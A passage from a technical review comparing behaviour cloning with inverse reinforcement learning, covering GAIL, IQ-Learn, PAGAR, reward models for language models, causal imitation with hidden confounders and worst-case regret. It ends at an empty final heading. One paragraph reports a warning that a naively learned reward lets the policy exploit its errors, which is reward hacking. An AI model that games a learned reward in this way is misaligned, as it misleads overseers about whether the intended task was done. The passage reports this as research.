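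The comparison with IRL still suggests other objectives. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, explain that fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrators wrote, which encourages it to cover all their answers. Reversing the divergence penalises answers that the demonstrators would be unlikely to write, so the model concentrates on some of their typical ones. This objective needs a discriminator, as in GAIL, because the demonstrators' probabilities are unknown. Sun and van der Schaar also train an explicit reward model on demonstrations, which fits the definition of IRL much better. They warn that a naive version of this leads to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the learned reward.

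### What each method returns

| Method | What it fits | What it returns | Does the reward survive a change of environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, including supervised fine-tuning | The expert's actions in the expert's states | A policy | The log-policy reward only reproduces the old policy |
| Feature matching | The expert's feature totals | A mixture of policies | No guarantee, because the weights are only a tool for finding the mixture |
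| Maximum-entropy IRL | The expert's feature totals, by maximum likelihood | A reward and a policy | Only if the features or other assumptions exclude harmful alternatives |
| GAIL | The expert's occupancy measure | A policy | No, the ideal reward is constant at convergence |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | The expert's occupancy measure | A policy and the expert's advantage | No, it favours the actions that were best before |
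| AIRL, reward on states only | The expert's occupancy measure | A policy and a reward | Yes, up to a constant, if the true reward is state-only and the other conditions hold |
| IQ-Learn | The expert's occupancy measure, with an entropy bonus | One function that gives both a policy and a reward | Not in general, because the reward depends on the old dynamics |
| DPO | Preferences between answers to the same prompt | A policy and an implicit reward | Not guaranteed for new kinds of prompt, and scores aren't comparable across prompts |

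## When is recovering a reward worth the trouble?

Recovering a reward takes more work than cloning, because the learner then needs either a model of the environment or practice in it to turn the reward into a policy. Advocates of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) argue that the extra work is worthwhile because a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does, it stays valid when the environment changes, and people can inspect it.

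In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. Their theory favoured cloning, but their experimental results depended on the kind of reward the expert was pursuing.

### What the bounds favour

For tasks that never end, Piot and colleagues proved that a cloned policy satisfies

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

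where $\varepsilon$ is the clone's error rate on the expert's states and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The bound holds for every reward function. It assumes that the demonstrations cover states as often as the expert visits them in the long run. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the horizon, this is the classical quadratic bound again, and it is just as loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is $200R_{\max}$, which is the entire range of possible values.

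They compared this with the bound for SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL), a method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. SCIRL estimates the feature totals that follow each action if the expert continues from there, and then looks for weights that make the expert's actions score highest. If $\hat R$ is the reward it finds, then

$$V_{\hat R}(\pi^*) - V_{\hat R}(\pi_E) \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\hat R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon_Q\right)$$

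where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $\hat R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ comes from errors in the estimated feature totals. The factor $C$ is at least 1 and can be much larger, because $\pi^*$ may visit states that the expert rarely does. Compared with cloning, estimating a reward adds sources of error and removes none, so Piot and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to do it.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The cloning bound applies to the true reward, whereas the SCIRL bound only limits how far the expert is from optimal under the inferred reward, which a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy trivially. Both are also upper bounds, so the method with the worse bound can still make smaller errors in practice.

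### Experiments on random problems

Piot and colleagues then generated 100 random decision processes, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions per state. Each action had 2 to 5 possible next states. The expert was optimal for a reward that the learners never saw, and each learner received a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. They compared cloning with SCIRL and with Relative Entropy IRL, which also uses trajectories from a random policy. They repeated the experiment with three kinds of reward, and later changed the transition probabilities after the demonstrations.

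| True reward | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for every state-action pair | Cloning did better as the data grew | Cloning did better |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | IRL improved and cloning got slightly worse | With enough data, IRL beat even a perfect copy of the expert |
| A random value for every state, whatever the action | IRL did better than cloning | IRL beat a perfect copy with less data |

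Compactness explains part of this pattern. In a problem with 75 states and 7 actions, the first kind of reward consists of 525 numbers, while an optimal policy consists of only 75 choices. Cloning won in this case, where the reward is the longer description of the task. The sparse reward is more compact, with at most about 10 nonzero values. But compactness doesn't explain why IRL did best with the state-only reward, which has 75 values, as many as the policy has choices.

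Piot and colleagues suggest that the benefit of recovering a reward depends on how much an action's value comes from its later effects, though they had no theorem to support this explanation. If every action has its own immediate reward, a wrong choice does little harm because similar rewards are available from the next state. If the reward depends only on the state, an action matters only because of where it leads, and one mistake can take the learner off the expert's path. Planning takes those later effects into account, but a classifier trained on single decisions doesn't.

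The IRL methods also had the advantage of planning with the exact transition probabilities, while cloning used only the demonstrations. Piot and colleagues made this reasonable choice so that planning errors wouldn't obscure the quality of the inferred rewards, but it means that IRL's lead comes partly from knowing the environment. An engineer without a simulator would not get the same benefit.

The test of the claim about changed environments used 50 altered versions of each problem. Each action could still lead to the same next states as before, but with new probabilities. In this test, a cloning method can at best reproduce the expert's old policy exactly. IRL outperformed that policy with the sparse and state-only rewards. With a separate reward for every state-action pair, the old policy remained nearly optimal because the best action had never depended much on what happened next, so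 a recovered reward could improve little on it.

These results are averages over random problems, so they don't conflict with the worst cases that Skalse and Abate found for changed environments. Piot and colleagues propose learning one reward from demonstrations in several versions of an environment, which should also narrow down the possible rewards.

### A reward can fit the data and miss the task

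Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a reward that fits the demonstrations from one that fits the task. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking in which no unacceptable policy ranks above an acceptable one. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. An inferred reward can explain the demonstrations but fail this test, for example because there are few demonstrations or the expert worked in an environment with different dynamics. The policy that maximises such a reward may be unacceptable, and optimising the reward more thoroughly won't help.

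Their remedy is to keep a whole set of candidate rewards $\mathcal{R}$, containing every reward under which the expert comes close enough to the best possible performance. They then look for the policy

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the policy's regret under $r$, measured against the best policy for $r$. In practice, PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward) trains one network, the antagonist, to score as highly as possible on the current reward, and another, the protagonist, to match that score. A search then changes the reward to the one in the candidate set on which the protagonist trails the antagonist by the most.

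In the rug example, suppose the detour has grown to 8 steps and the candidates are all the penalties from 2 to 20, which fit data set A. Crossing risks a regret of 14 if the penalty is 20, while going round risks only 4 if the penalty is 2, so going round is safer. (If the robot can randomise, it minimises its worst-case regret, at about 3.1, by going round 78% of the time.) But if the candidates stop at a penalty of 8, crossing risks a regret of only 2 and looks safer, even though going round is better for every penalty between 6 and 8. Data set A puts no upper limit on the penalty, so the engineer's choice of limit determines how cautious the robot will be.

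Zhou and Li's guarantees require that the set of candidate rewards include an aligned one, that the aligned rewards clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and that some policy do well across the whole set. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to be easier to meet in tasks with a clear success or failure. The engineer has to choose how wide to make the set without knowing which rewards are aligned. They suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it according to how the trained policy performs, which requires some way to judge that performance.

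PAGAR was tested in mazes where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. When agents were given ten demonstrations from one maze and trained in three different layouts, PAGAR did better than GAIL, a GAIL variant and IQ-Learn. It also learned the original mazes from a single demonstration with less practice than the GAIL variant. In simulated robot tasks with recorded data only, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the score from 80.8 to 92.9 on a running task and from 113.3 to 121 on a four-legged robot, but the score on a walking task stayed at 108.4.

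*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also works with sets of possible rewards, using suboptimal demonstrators. One of its experiments trains a language model on arithmetic questions that take up to five tool calls to answer. The paper warns that such methods can inherit systematic errors from the demonstrators.

### Why would a reward model help a language model?

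In a language model, adding a token to the text always has the same effect, so the argument about changed dynamics doesn't apply. Yet developers of the most capable models usually train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning on it, instead of fitting the policy directly to the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why this works. They mostly studied people's comparisons between answers, but argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations.

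The success of the two-stage procedure is puzzling because, by the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. The reward model learns only from the human comparisons, so scoring the policy's new answers with it adds no further human judgement. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and every optimisation is exact, training in two stages gives the same policy as fitting one directly to the comparisons.

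They have a related result for demonstrations. SPIN, a self-play method, pairs each demonstration with an answer from the model itself and trains the model to prefer the demonstration. In a version with a linear loss, the model's own answers $y$ contribute nothing on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The average update is therefore the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

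In practice the two approaches gave different results. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, both offline and online. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. The online version first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, then sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries, even though both versions started from the same model and took the same number of training steps. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points however much of the comparison data they used. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained offline.

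They examined five possible explanations before reaching the one they favour.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | A reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they contain no new information |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from it |
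| More samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when a single model had written all the answers |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which leaves the difference unexplained |

Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but they prefer to explain the result by a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, someone can learn from successful paths through a maze to check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To walk the maze, they would need to learn the right direction in every cell. If training finds simple reward models more easily than complicated ones, reinforcement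 learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the improvement comes from a preference for simple rewards, not from extra information. The explanation also restates the compactness argument for IRL.

If they are right, the advantage of online training should disappear when checking an answer is no simpler than writing it. They first tested this with two-word summaries, where online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. They then scored full summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human reference summary. To calculate this score, a reward model would need to have learned the reference summary of every post, and a model that had learned them could simply write them out. Online training gave no improvement in this test. In a separate test on ordinary summaries,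 a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good answers about as well as one the same size as the policy.

The two tests are persuasive because the hypothesis could easily have failed them. They aren't conclusive, since a two-word summary may also leave less room for improvement of any kind.

Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model predicted preferences better than a policy's implicit reward did, and attributed this to the policy having to learn the harder skill of generation. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge that explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where they prove that a policy can be an accurate verifier without learning to generate. An implicit reward measures how much more likely the policy is to write an answer than a reference model is. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts,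 the policy can triple that probability, score the answer highly, and still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward model can recognize correct answers that it can't generate. They tested it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the real cycle over a false one 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), even though the policy never generated a correct cycle. They argue that implicit rewards do worse because they depend more on the exact words. Implicit models were less reliable than explicit models on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as good or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. These results undermine one of the arguments for the generation-verification gap, though they don't explain the results with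 two-word summaries and ROUGE-L.

Even if verifying a solution is simpler than producing one, a verifier may be hard to learn from demonstrations. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theorem about experts who solve the same problem in varied ways. With $n$ demonstrations, an imitating policy's shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas a verifier's error shrinks as $H/n$. But that verifier is trained on data that include rewards, which an imitation learner doesn't have. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that learning to check reasoning from a perfect verifier's transcripts can take more examples than interactive training, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the class of possible verifiers.

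### Learning the reward from demonstrations alone

Researchers have inferred useful rewards for language models without any human comparisons. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recommends inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for this, arguing that the regret of behavioral cloning grows with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because cloning with log loss can often avoid quadratic growth. The experiments that inferred useful rewards are better evidence for IRL than the regret argument.

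A discriminator's output can serve as the reward, as in GAIL, but Sun and van der Schaar point out that the discriminator may learn to recognise the author, through a favourite verb or style of formatting, instead of the quality of the answer. They therefore fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then trained the reward model to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from versions of one model, so their differences are more likely to reflect what the demonstrations taught.

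They then used this reward to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the chosen answer to the fine-tuned model's ordinary one 93.2% of the time and the reverse 2.9% of the time. On a test of harmlessness, the figures were 67.7% and 17.6%. Against answers chosen by a reward model trained on human preferences, theirs won 42.2% of the time and lost 22.7% on harmlessness, but won 31.8% and lost 38.3% on helpfulness. These are strong results for a method that uses no preference data. However, GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

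Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to language models. Their version minimises, over the demonstrations,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning. The expression inside the square is IQ-Learn's implicit reward, so the second term discourages large rewards, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back plain fine-tuning. The method needs no answers from the model during training. On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, Wulfmeier and colleagues report more varied answers and small gains in performance, most clearly in mathematics and reasoning. They got these gains without training a new policy on the recovered reward, which suggests that adding an IRL objective to cloning can help even if nobody uses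 the reward afterwards.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, alternated between training a reward model and training a policy. The reward model learned to score the demonstrations higher than the policy's latest answers, and the policy was then trained to increase its reward under the updated model. In the first experiment, the demonstrations were 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After a 1-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on these, its summaries beat the larger model's 24% of the time, and the IRL procedure raised this to 33%. The second experiment, on dialogue, started with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 60.0% to 62.8%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. Its accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 59.7% to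 58.1%.

More recent work applies the idea to reasoning, particularly where no program can check the answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy and a critic together on experts' final answers, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) likewise learns a reward from reference answers, without worked solutions. But when a reward and a policy train together, success may show only that the reward was useful for that policy at that time, as with GAIL. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from complete solutions and also uses it to rank new answers and locate errors within them.

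### Can people inspect a learned reward?

If a robot's inferred reward contains a rug penalty of 3, the rug's owner can read that number and object to it. Few modern rewards can be inspected this easily. A reward model for language is usually a neural network about as large as the policy, and nobody can tell what it rewards by reading its parameters.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) try to restore this advantage. Their method, PARED, learns a reward over a small set of features of the whole response, using a simple discriminator that separates demonstrations from the policy's answers. They report improvements from ranking answers with this reward and from training on it, with or without earlier fine-tuning.

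A reward built from a small set of features is easy to read, but it can only include features the researchers thought of. The weights can also be misleading. A discriminator learns how the demonstrations differ from the policy's answers, so if those answers are already as polite as the demonstrations, politeness can get a weight of zero. A reader might wrongly conclude that the demonstrators didn't care about it.

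People can still test a reward they can't interpret. Zeng and colleagues ran their dialogue reward model on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. Its overall accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8% during training, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Their policy benchmarks didn't include a comparable safety test. Having an explicit reward gave them a chance to find this problem before optimising the reward further, although the test depended on people having already decided which answers were better.

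### Choosing between the two routes

Cloning makes more sense when the learner will work in the setting where the expert was recorded, and when the current state is mostly enough to identify a good action. It is also the practical choice if the learner has no simulator and no safe way to practise. In these conditions, recovering a reward means estimating one more thing, and the learner may have no good way to plan with it.

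Recovering a reward is more likely to be worthwhile when actions matter mainly for their consequences, and the learner can predict those consequences or discover them through practice. If the environment will change, the engineer also needs a reason to trust the reward in the new one, such as demonstrations from several environments or a well-founded restriction on the reward's form. When several plausible rewards would lead to different behaviour, training against all of them is safer than picking one, provided the set includes the serious possibilities.

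For language models, the best reason to learn a reward is that good answers are easier to recognise than to write. The case for a separate reward model is therefore stronger for long summaries or mathematical reasoning than for very short answers. If the developer has only demonstrations, an inexpensive first step is to fine-tune on them and then test whether a learned reward can pick out the better of the model's own answers before starting reinforcement learning.

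## What can be known about an imitator's performance if the reward is never observed?

However an imitator was trained, someone has to decide whether it is good enough to use. They can't run the policy and add up its rewards, as they could in ordinary reinforcement learning, because neither the demonstrations nor the imitator's own episodes come with rewards.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study what can be concluded about an imitator's performance when the reward is unobserved. They represent the environment as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some variables may be missing from the data. An intervention, written $do(\pi)$, replaces the expert's way of choosing actions with the policy $\pi$ and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged.

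### Why more data doesn't help

A quantity is identifiable if the diagram and unlimited data leave only one possible value for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward is not identifiable when the reward is missing from the data, because two environments can produce identical recordings but give different rewards.

In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a driver sets the distance to the car in front to 0 or 1, and picks 1 in 90% of episodes. The reward is $\alpha$ times the distance, with $\alpha$ unknown. A policy that picks 1 with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $\alpha q$. Since $\alpha$ affects neither the driver's choices nor the distances, more recordings wouldn't narrow down its value. Even its sign is unknown, so the data don't determine which of two policies is better.

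The theorem allows any connection between the expert's behaviour and the reward, including none. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can conclude more only by assuming a connection, for example that expert A goes round the rug because that is the optimal route.

### Matching the expert without measuring either

A clone of the driver also picks 1 in 90% of episodes. Its expected reward is $0.9\alpha$, the same as the driver's, whatever $\alpha$ is. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if one can calculate from the recorded data a policy $\pi$ such that

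$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every environment that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of the reward $Y$ when the imitator acts, and the right side is its distribution when the expert acts. The imitator's regret to the expert is then zero, although nobody knows how well either of them performs.

Neither imitability nor identifiability implies the other. The driver's performance is imitable but not identifiable. The opposite can happen when a hidden variable $U$ influences both the expert's action and the reward, and the action affects the reward only through a recorded variable $W$. If the data include the reward, the expected reward of every policy is identifiable by a standard result, the front-door criterion. But suppose the expert copies $U$, $W$ equals the action, and the reward is 1 when $W$ matches $U$ and 0 otherwise. The expert always scores 1. An imitator that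 can't see $U$ scores 0.5 on average, whatever its policy, so it can't match the expert even with reward data.

### A perfect copy that scores half

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with drones that film cars on a highway. The drones record the positions and speeds of a car and the one in front of it, but not the front car's tail light, which the driver behind also uses. Let $Z$ summarise the positions and speeds, $L$ the tail light, $X$ the driver's acceleration and $Y$ the reward. Every variable is 0 or 1. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. The environment is

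$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad X = Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = X \oplus Z \oplus L$$

where $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair coins.

| $Z$ | $U$ | Tail light $L$ | Driver's action $X$ | Driver's reward | Reward for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver always scores 1. The drone data contain only $Z$ and $X$, and the driver accelerates half the time for either value of $Z$. A perfect clone of the visible behaviour therefore accelerates at random with probability 0.5, so it picks the right action half the time and scores 0.5. No policy based on $Z$ can do better, because the right action depends on $U$, which is independent of $Z$.

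A test on fresh drone data wouldn't detect this failure, because the clone reproduces the frequencies of $Z$ and $X$ exactly. The squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories is 0 for the visible variables but about 0.59 when the tail light is included. The bound that converts this distance into regret still holds, but only for trajectories that contain everything the reward depends on.

Inferring a reward doesn't solve the problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* considers a simpler version in which the learner sees the outcome $Y$ and knows that the reward is a positive multiple of it. The driver always uses the tail light correctly, so in the data the outcome is 1 after either action. A standard IRL method would therefore rate every policy as highly as the driver's, but the imitator gets only half the driver's reward.

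The exclusive-or functions are an extreme choice because they make the visible information useless. On a real road, a shrinking gap would often show that the car in front is braking, so a clone would lose less. But a loss can also occur in less contrived settings. Suppose the owner takes the rug away for cleaning one day in ten, and the expert crosses the bare floor on exactly those days. The recorded routes look just like data set B. The expert averages $0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -3.8$. A clone that can't see whether the rug is there crosses on random days, usually over the rug, and averages −4.7, which is worse than the −4 it would earn by always going round.

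A clone of data set B has zero regret if the crossings were slips or whims, but a regret of 0.9 if they reflect information that only the expert had. We therefore can't determine even the imitator's regret relative to the expert from the recorded routes without assuming something about what the expert could see.

### When hidden information is harmless

A learner can sometimes imitate an expert well even when the two sense different things. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021), a human driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has no microphone. If its cameras show all the cars whose positions determine whether a horn sounds, it can work out the driver's response and score 1, but without side cameras it scores 0.5.

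What matters is whether the hidden information links the action to the reward in some way other than through the action's own effects. In the tail-light example it does, because the light influences both the driver and the reward. Such a link is called a backdoor path, here $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ be the diagram after one removes every arrow leaving the action. This removes the action's own effects, so any remaining dependence between action and reward comes from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if the imitator can observe some set of variables $C$ for which

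$$(Y \perp X \mid C)_{\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}}$$

This condition means that once $C$ is known, the expert's action gives no further information about the reward except through its effects. When it holds, cloning the expert's action from $C$ is enough, and the policy is $\pi(x \mid c) = P(x \mid c)$. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no separate effect on the reward, the positions and speeds would be a suitable $C$, and ignoring the light would no longer lower the clone's reward.

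Checking the condition requires knowing which variables the reward depends on, because the diagram includes the arrows into $Y$, but it doesn't require knowing the reward function. Someone has to decide whether there is an arrow from the tail light to the reward, and data without rewards can't test that decision. When the condition fails, no method works in every environment that fits the diagram, although Zhang and colleagues show that the frequencies in the data sometimes still make imitation possible.

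### Several decisions in a row

Things get harder when the imitator makes several decisions. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are fair coins that the imitator can't see. The expert's first action is $X_1 = U_1$. Both the expert and the imitator then observe $Z = U_1 \oplus U_2$, and the expert's second action is $X_2 = Z$. The reward is

$$Y = \neg(X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus U_2)$$

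When the expert acts, each coin appears twice inside the brackets and cancels, so the reward is always 1. The imitator's first action can't depend on $U_1$, and its average reward is 0.5 whatever it does afterwards.

Under the usual extension of the backdoor condition to sequences, this case would wrongly count as imitable. In the expert's data, $X_1$ copies $U_1$, so $X_1$ and $Z$ together reveal $U_2$. Once the imitator chooses $X_1$, $X_1$ is no longer tied to $U_1$, and the second action no longer fits the first.

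Kumor and colleagues therefore check the actions in reverse order, using a diagram in which the imitator already makes all the later decisions. An action passes if the imitator's inputs satisfy the backdoor condition in that diagram, or if the action has no effect on the reward once the imitator has taken the later ones. For example, suppose that a driver sets a speed, then sees a sign and sets a new speed, and only the final speed matters. An imitator that chooses the second speed from the sign alone can get the first one wrong without affecting the reward. Kumor and colleagues prove that their criterion is necessary and sufficient.

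*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* compares ways of choosing the clone's inputs in 10,000 random environments for each of several diagrams. In one diagram, where the second decision could repair the first, the average gap to the expert was 0.04% with inputs chosen by the causal criterion, 0.26% with every visible variable, and 0.27% with only the visible causes of the expert's actions. In another diagram, using every visible variable was worse than using only the causes. These average gaps are far smaller than the gaps in the exclusive-or examples, so the criterion is more useful for ruling out very large gaps than for improving average performance.

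### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Copying can go wrong even when the learner sees everything the expert sees, because the learner can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. De Haan and colleagues called this causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the learner can learn to brake because the light is on.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the driver brakes ten times, for ten steps each. The light is on whenever the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" mispredicts the driver's action only on the first step of each braking period and the first step after it, which makes 20 errors, or 2%. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

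With enough data and a suitable policy class, log-loss cloning would find a better rule. But the recording contains few steps where the light and the driver's braking disagree, so a learner with limited data may learn the shortcut instead. Hiding the dashboard can therefore improve the car's driving even though it makes the driver's next action harder to predict.

De Haan and colleagues proposed learning policies that rely on different subsets of the inputs, then choosing between them by intervention. A researcher can either ask an expert what to do in states where the policies disagree, or run the policies and compare their returns. Comparing returns requires observing the reward, so only the expert's answers are available when the reward is never observed.

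### Language models that copy knowledge they don't have

Ortega and colleagues (2021) analysed a related problem, often called self-delusion, in models that predict sequences. For example, a language model might be trained on doctors' notes about injured wrists. Each doctor has seen an X-ray, but the model never receives one. In half the notes, the doctor first states that the wrist is broken, then recommends a cast. In the other half, the doctor first states that it isn't broken, then recommends rest.

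When the model writes a note for a new patient, it should begin with "broken" half the time, because that is the frequency in its data. Its own sentence then becomes part of the text it continues, and it recommends a cast. In the doctors' notes, that sentence was excellent evidence of a fracture:

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{the note states "broken"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

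When the model writes the sentence without an X-ray, the sentence is no evidence at all:

$$P(\text{broken} \mid do(\text{the model writes "broken"})) = 0.5$$

The model's notes match the doctors' notes perfectly as text, but half of them give the wrong diagnosis. The X-ray plays the same role as the tail light. As in Kumor and colleagues' example with two coins, the later recommendation depends on knowledge that the earlier sentence no longer contains.

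Ortega and colleagues argued that a model should treat its own outputs as interventions instead of evidence, and that it can learn to do this if an expert corrects those outputs during training. Another remedy, which follows from Zhang and colleagues' condition, is to collect demonstrations from people who have only the information the model will have. A doctor without an X-ray would write that the wrist might be broken and order an X-ray. This would not remove every false statement, since the demonstrators can also be wrong.

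### Judging an imitator by the worst reward

If the imitator's inputs are adequate, one can avoid guessing the reward by asking how badly the imitator could do under any reward. Foster and colleagues showed that a small Hellinger distance guarantees low regret. In an appendix they also prove a converse. For any environment and any two policies $\pi_E$ and $\hat\pi$, there is a reward with returns between 0 and $B$ such that

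$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \ge \frac{B}{6}\, D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi_E}\big)$$

So the further apart two policies are, the more regret some reward is sure to expose. The reward in the proof arrives at the end of the episode and equals

$$B\,\frac{P^{\pi_E}(\tau)}{P^{\pi_E}(\tau)+P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)}$$

This is $B$ times the output of an ideal GAIL discriminator that takes the whole trajectory as input. For a deterministic expert, the upper bound was $4B$ times the same squared distance, so the distance determines the worst-case regret to within a factor of 24.

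The reward in the proof may depend on everything that happened during the episode. If the reward has the form $R(s,a)$, two policies can differ in expected total reward only if they differ in how often they visit some state-action pair. Suppose one robot tosses a coin at the start and keeps to that side of a corridor, while another tosses a coin at every step to choose its side. If the state doesn't record the robot's previous side, both robots have the same expected total reward under any $R(s,a)$. Restricting the reward to this form makes no difference for language models, because the state already contains all the text so far.

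Judging an imitator by the worst possible reward penalises improvements as much as mistakes. Suppose expert B goes round the rug nine times in ten, one robot does so eight times in ten, and another always does. The worst reward for the first robot gives $B$ for going round and nothing for crossing, and the worst reward for the second does the reverse. Both robots have a worst-case regret of $0.1B$, but under the true reward the first has a regret of 0.8 and the second a regret of −0.8. If every reward is possible, only an exact copy of the expert is guaranteed to do no worse than the expert.

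### Choosing which rewards count

The alternative is to consider only a chosen class of rewards $\mathcal{R}$ and look for the policy

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big[V_R(\pi_E)-V_R(\pi)\big]$$

If the result is zero, the policy does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues set out moment matching, which uses this idea to compare imitation methods. A moment is the average of some function of the states and actions, such as the number of rug crossings per episode. An imitator that matches the expert's average for every function in a class also matches the expert's value under any reward in that class. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is a simple case.

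Swamy and colleagues also considered matching averages of $Q$, the expected return that follows an action, instead of averages of the reward. The learner can match reward averages by practising in the environment. It can match averages of $Q$ on states the expert visited using demonstrations alone, but small errors may then add up over the episode. To match them on states it visits itself, it needs an expert who can answer questions.

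The choice of class can change which policy looks best. In the rug example, let each step cost 1, let the rug penalty be $p$, and let the robot go round with probability $q$. Its regret to expert B is

$$(0.9-q)(p-2)$$

If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 20, the safest policy is to copy expert B, with $q=0.9$. For a lower $q$, the worst case is a penalty of 20, and for a higher $q$ it is a penalty of 0. If the engineer is sure that $p$ is at least 3, the safest policy is always to go round, which beats expert B by at least 0.1 for every penalty in that range. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the safest policy changes only because the engineer assumes something different about the penalty.

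Choosing a class means assuming that the true reward is in it or close to something in it. If some reward in the class gives every trajectory a return within $\eta$ of its true return, then the true regret is at most the worst-case regret plus $2\eta$. But nobody can measure $\eta$ without seeing the true reward. Suppose the rewards in the class depend only on steps and rug crossings, and the imitator matches the expert on both but scratches the furniture. Its worst-case regret is zero, but its true regret depends on how much the owner cares about the furniture. Including rewards that depend on scratches would fix this omission, but if the class grew to cover everything an owner might care about, the imitator would eventually have to copy the expert exactly again.

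### From relative to absolute quality

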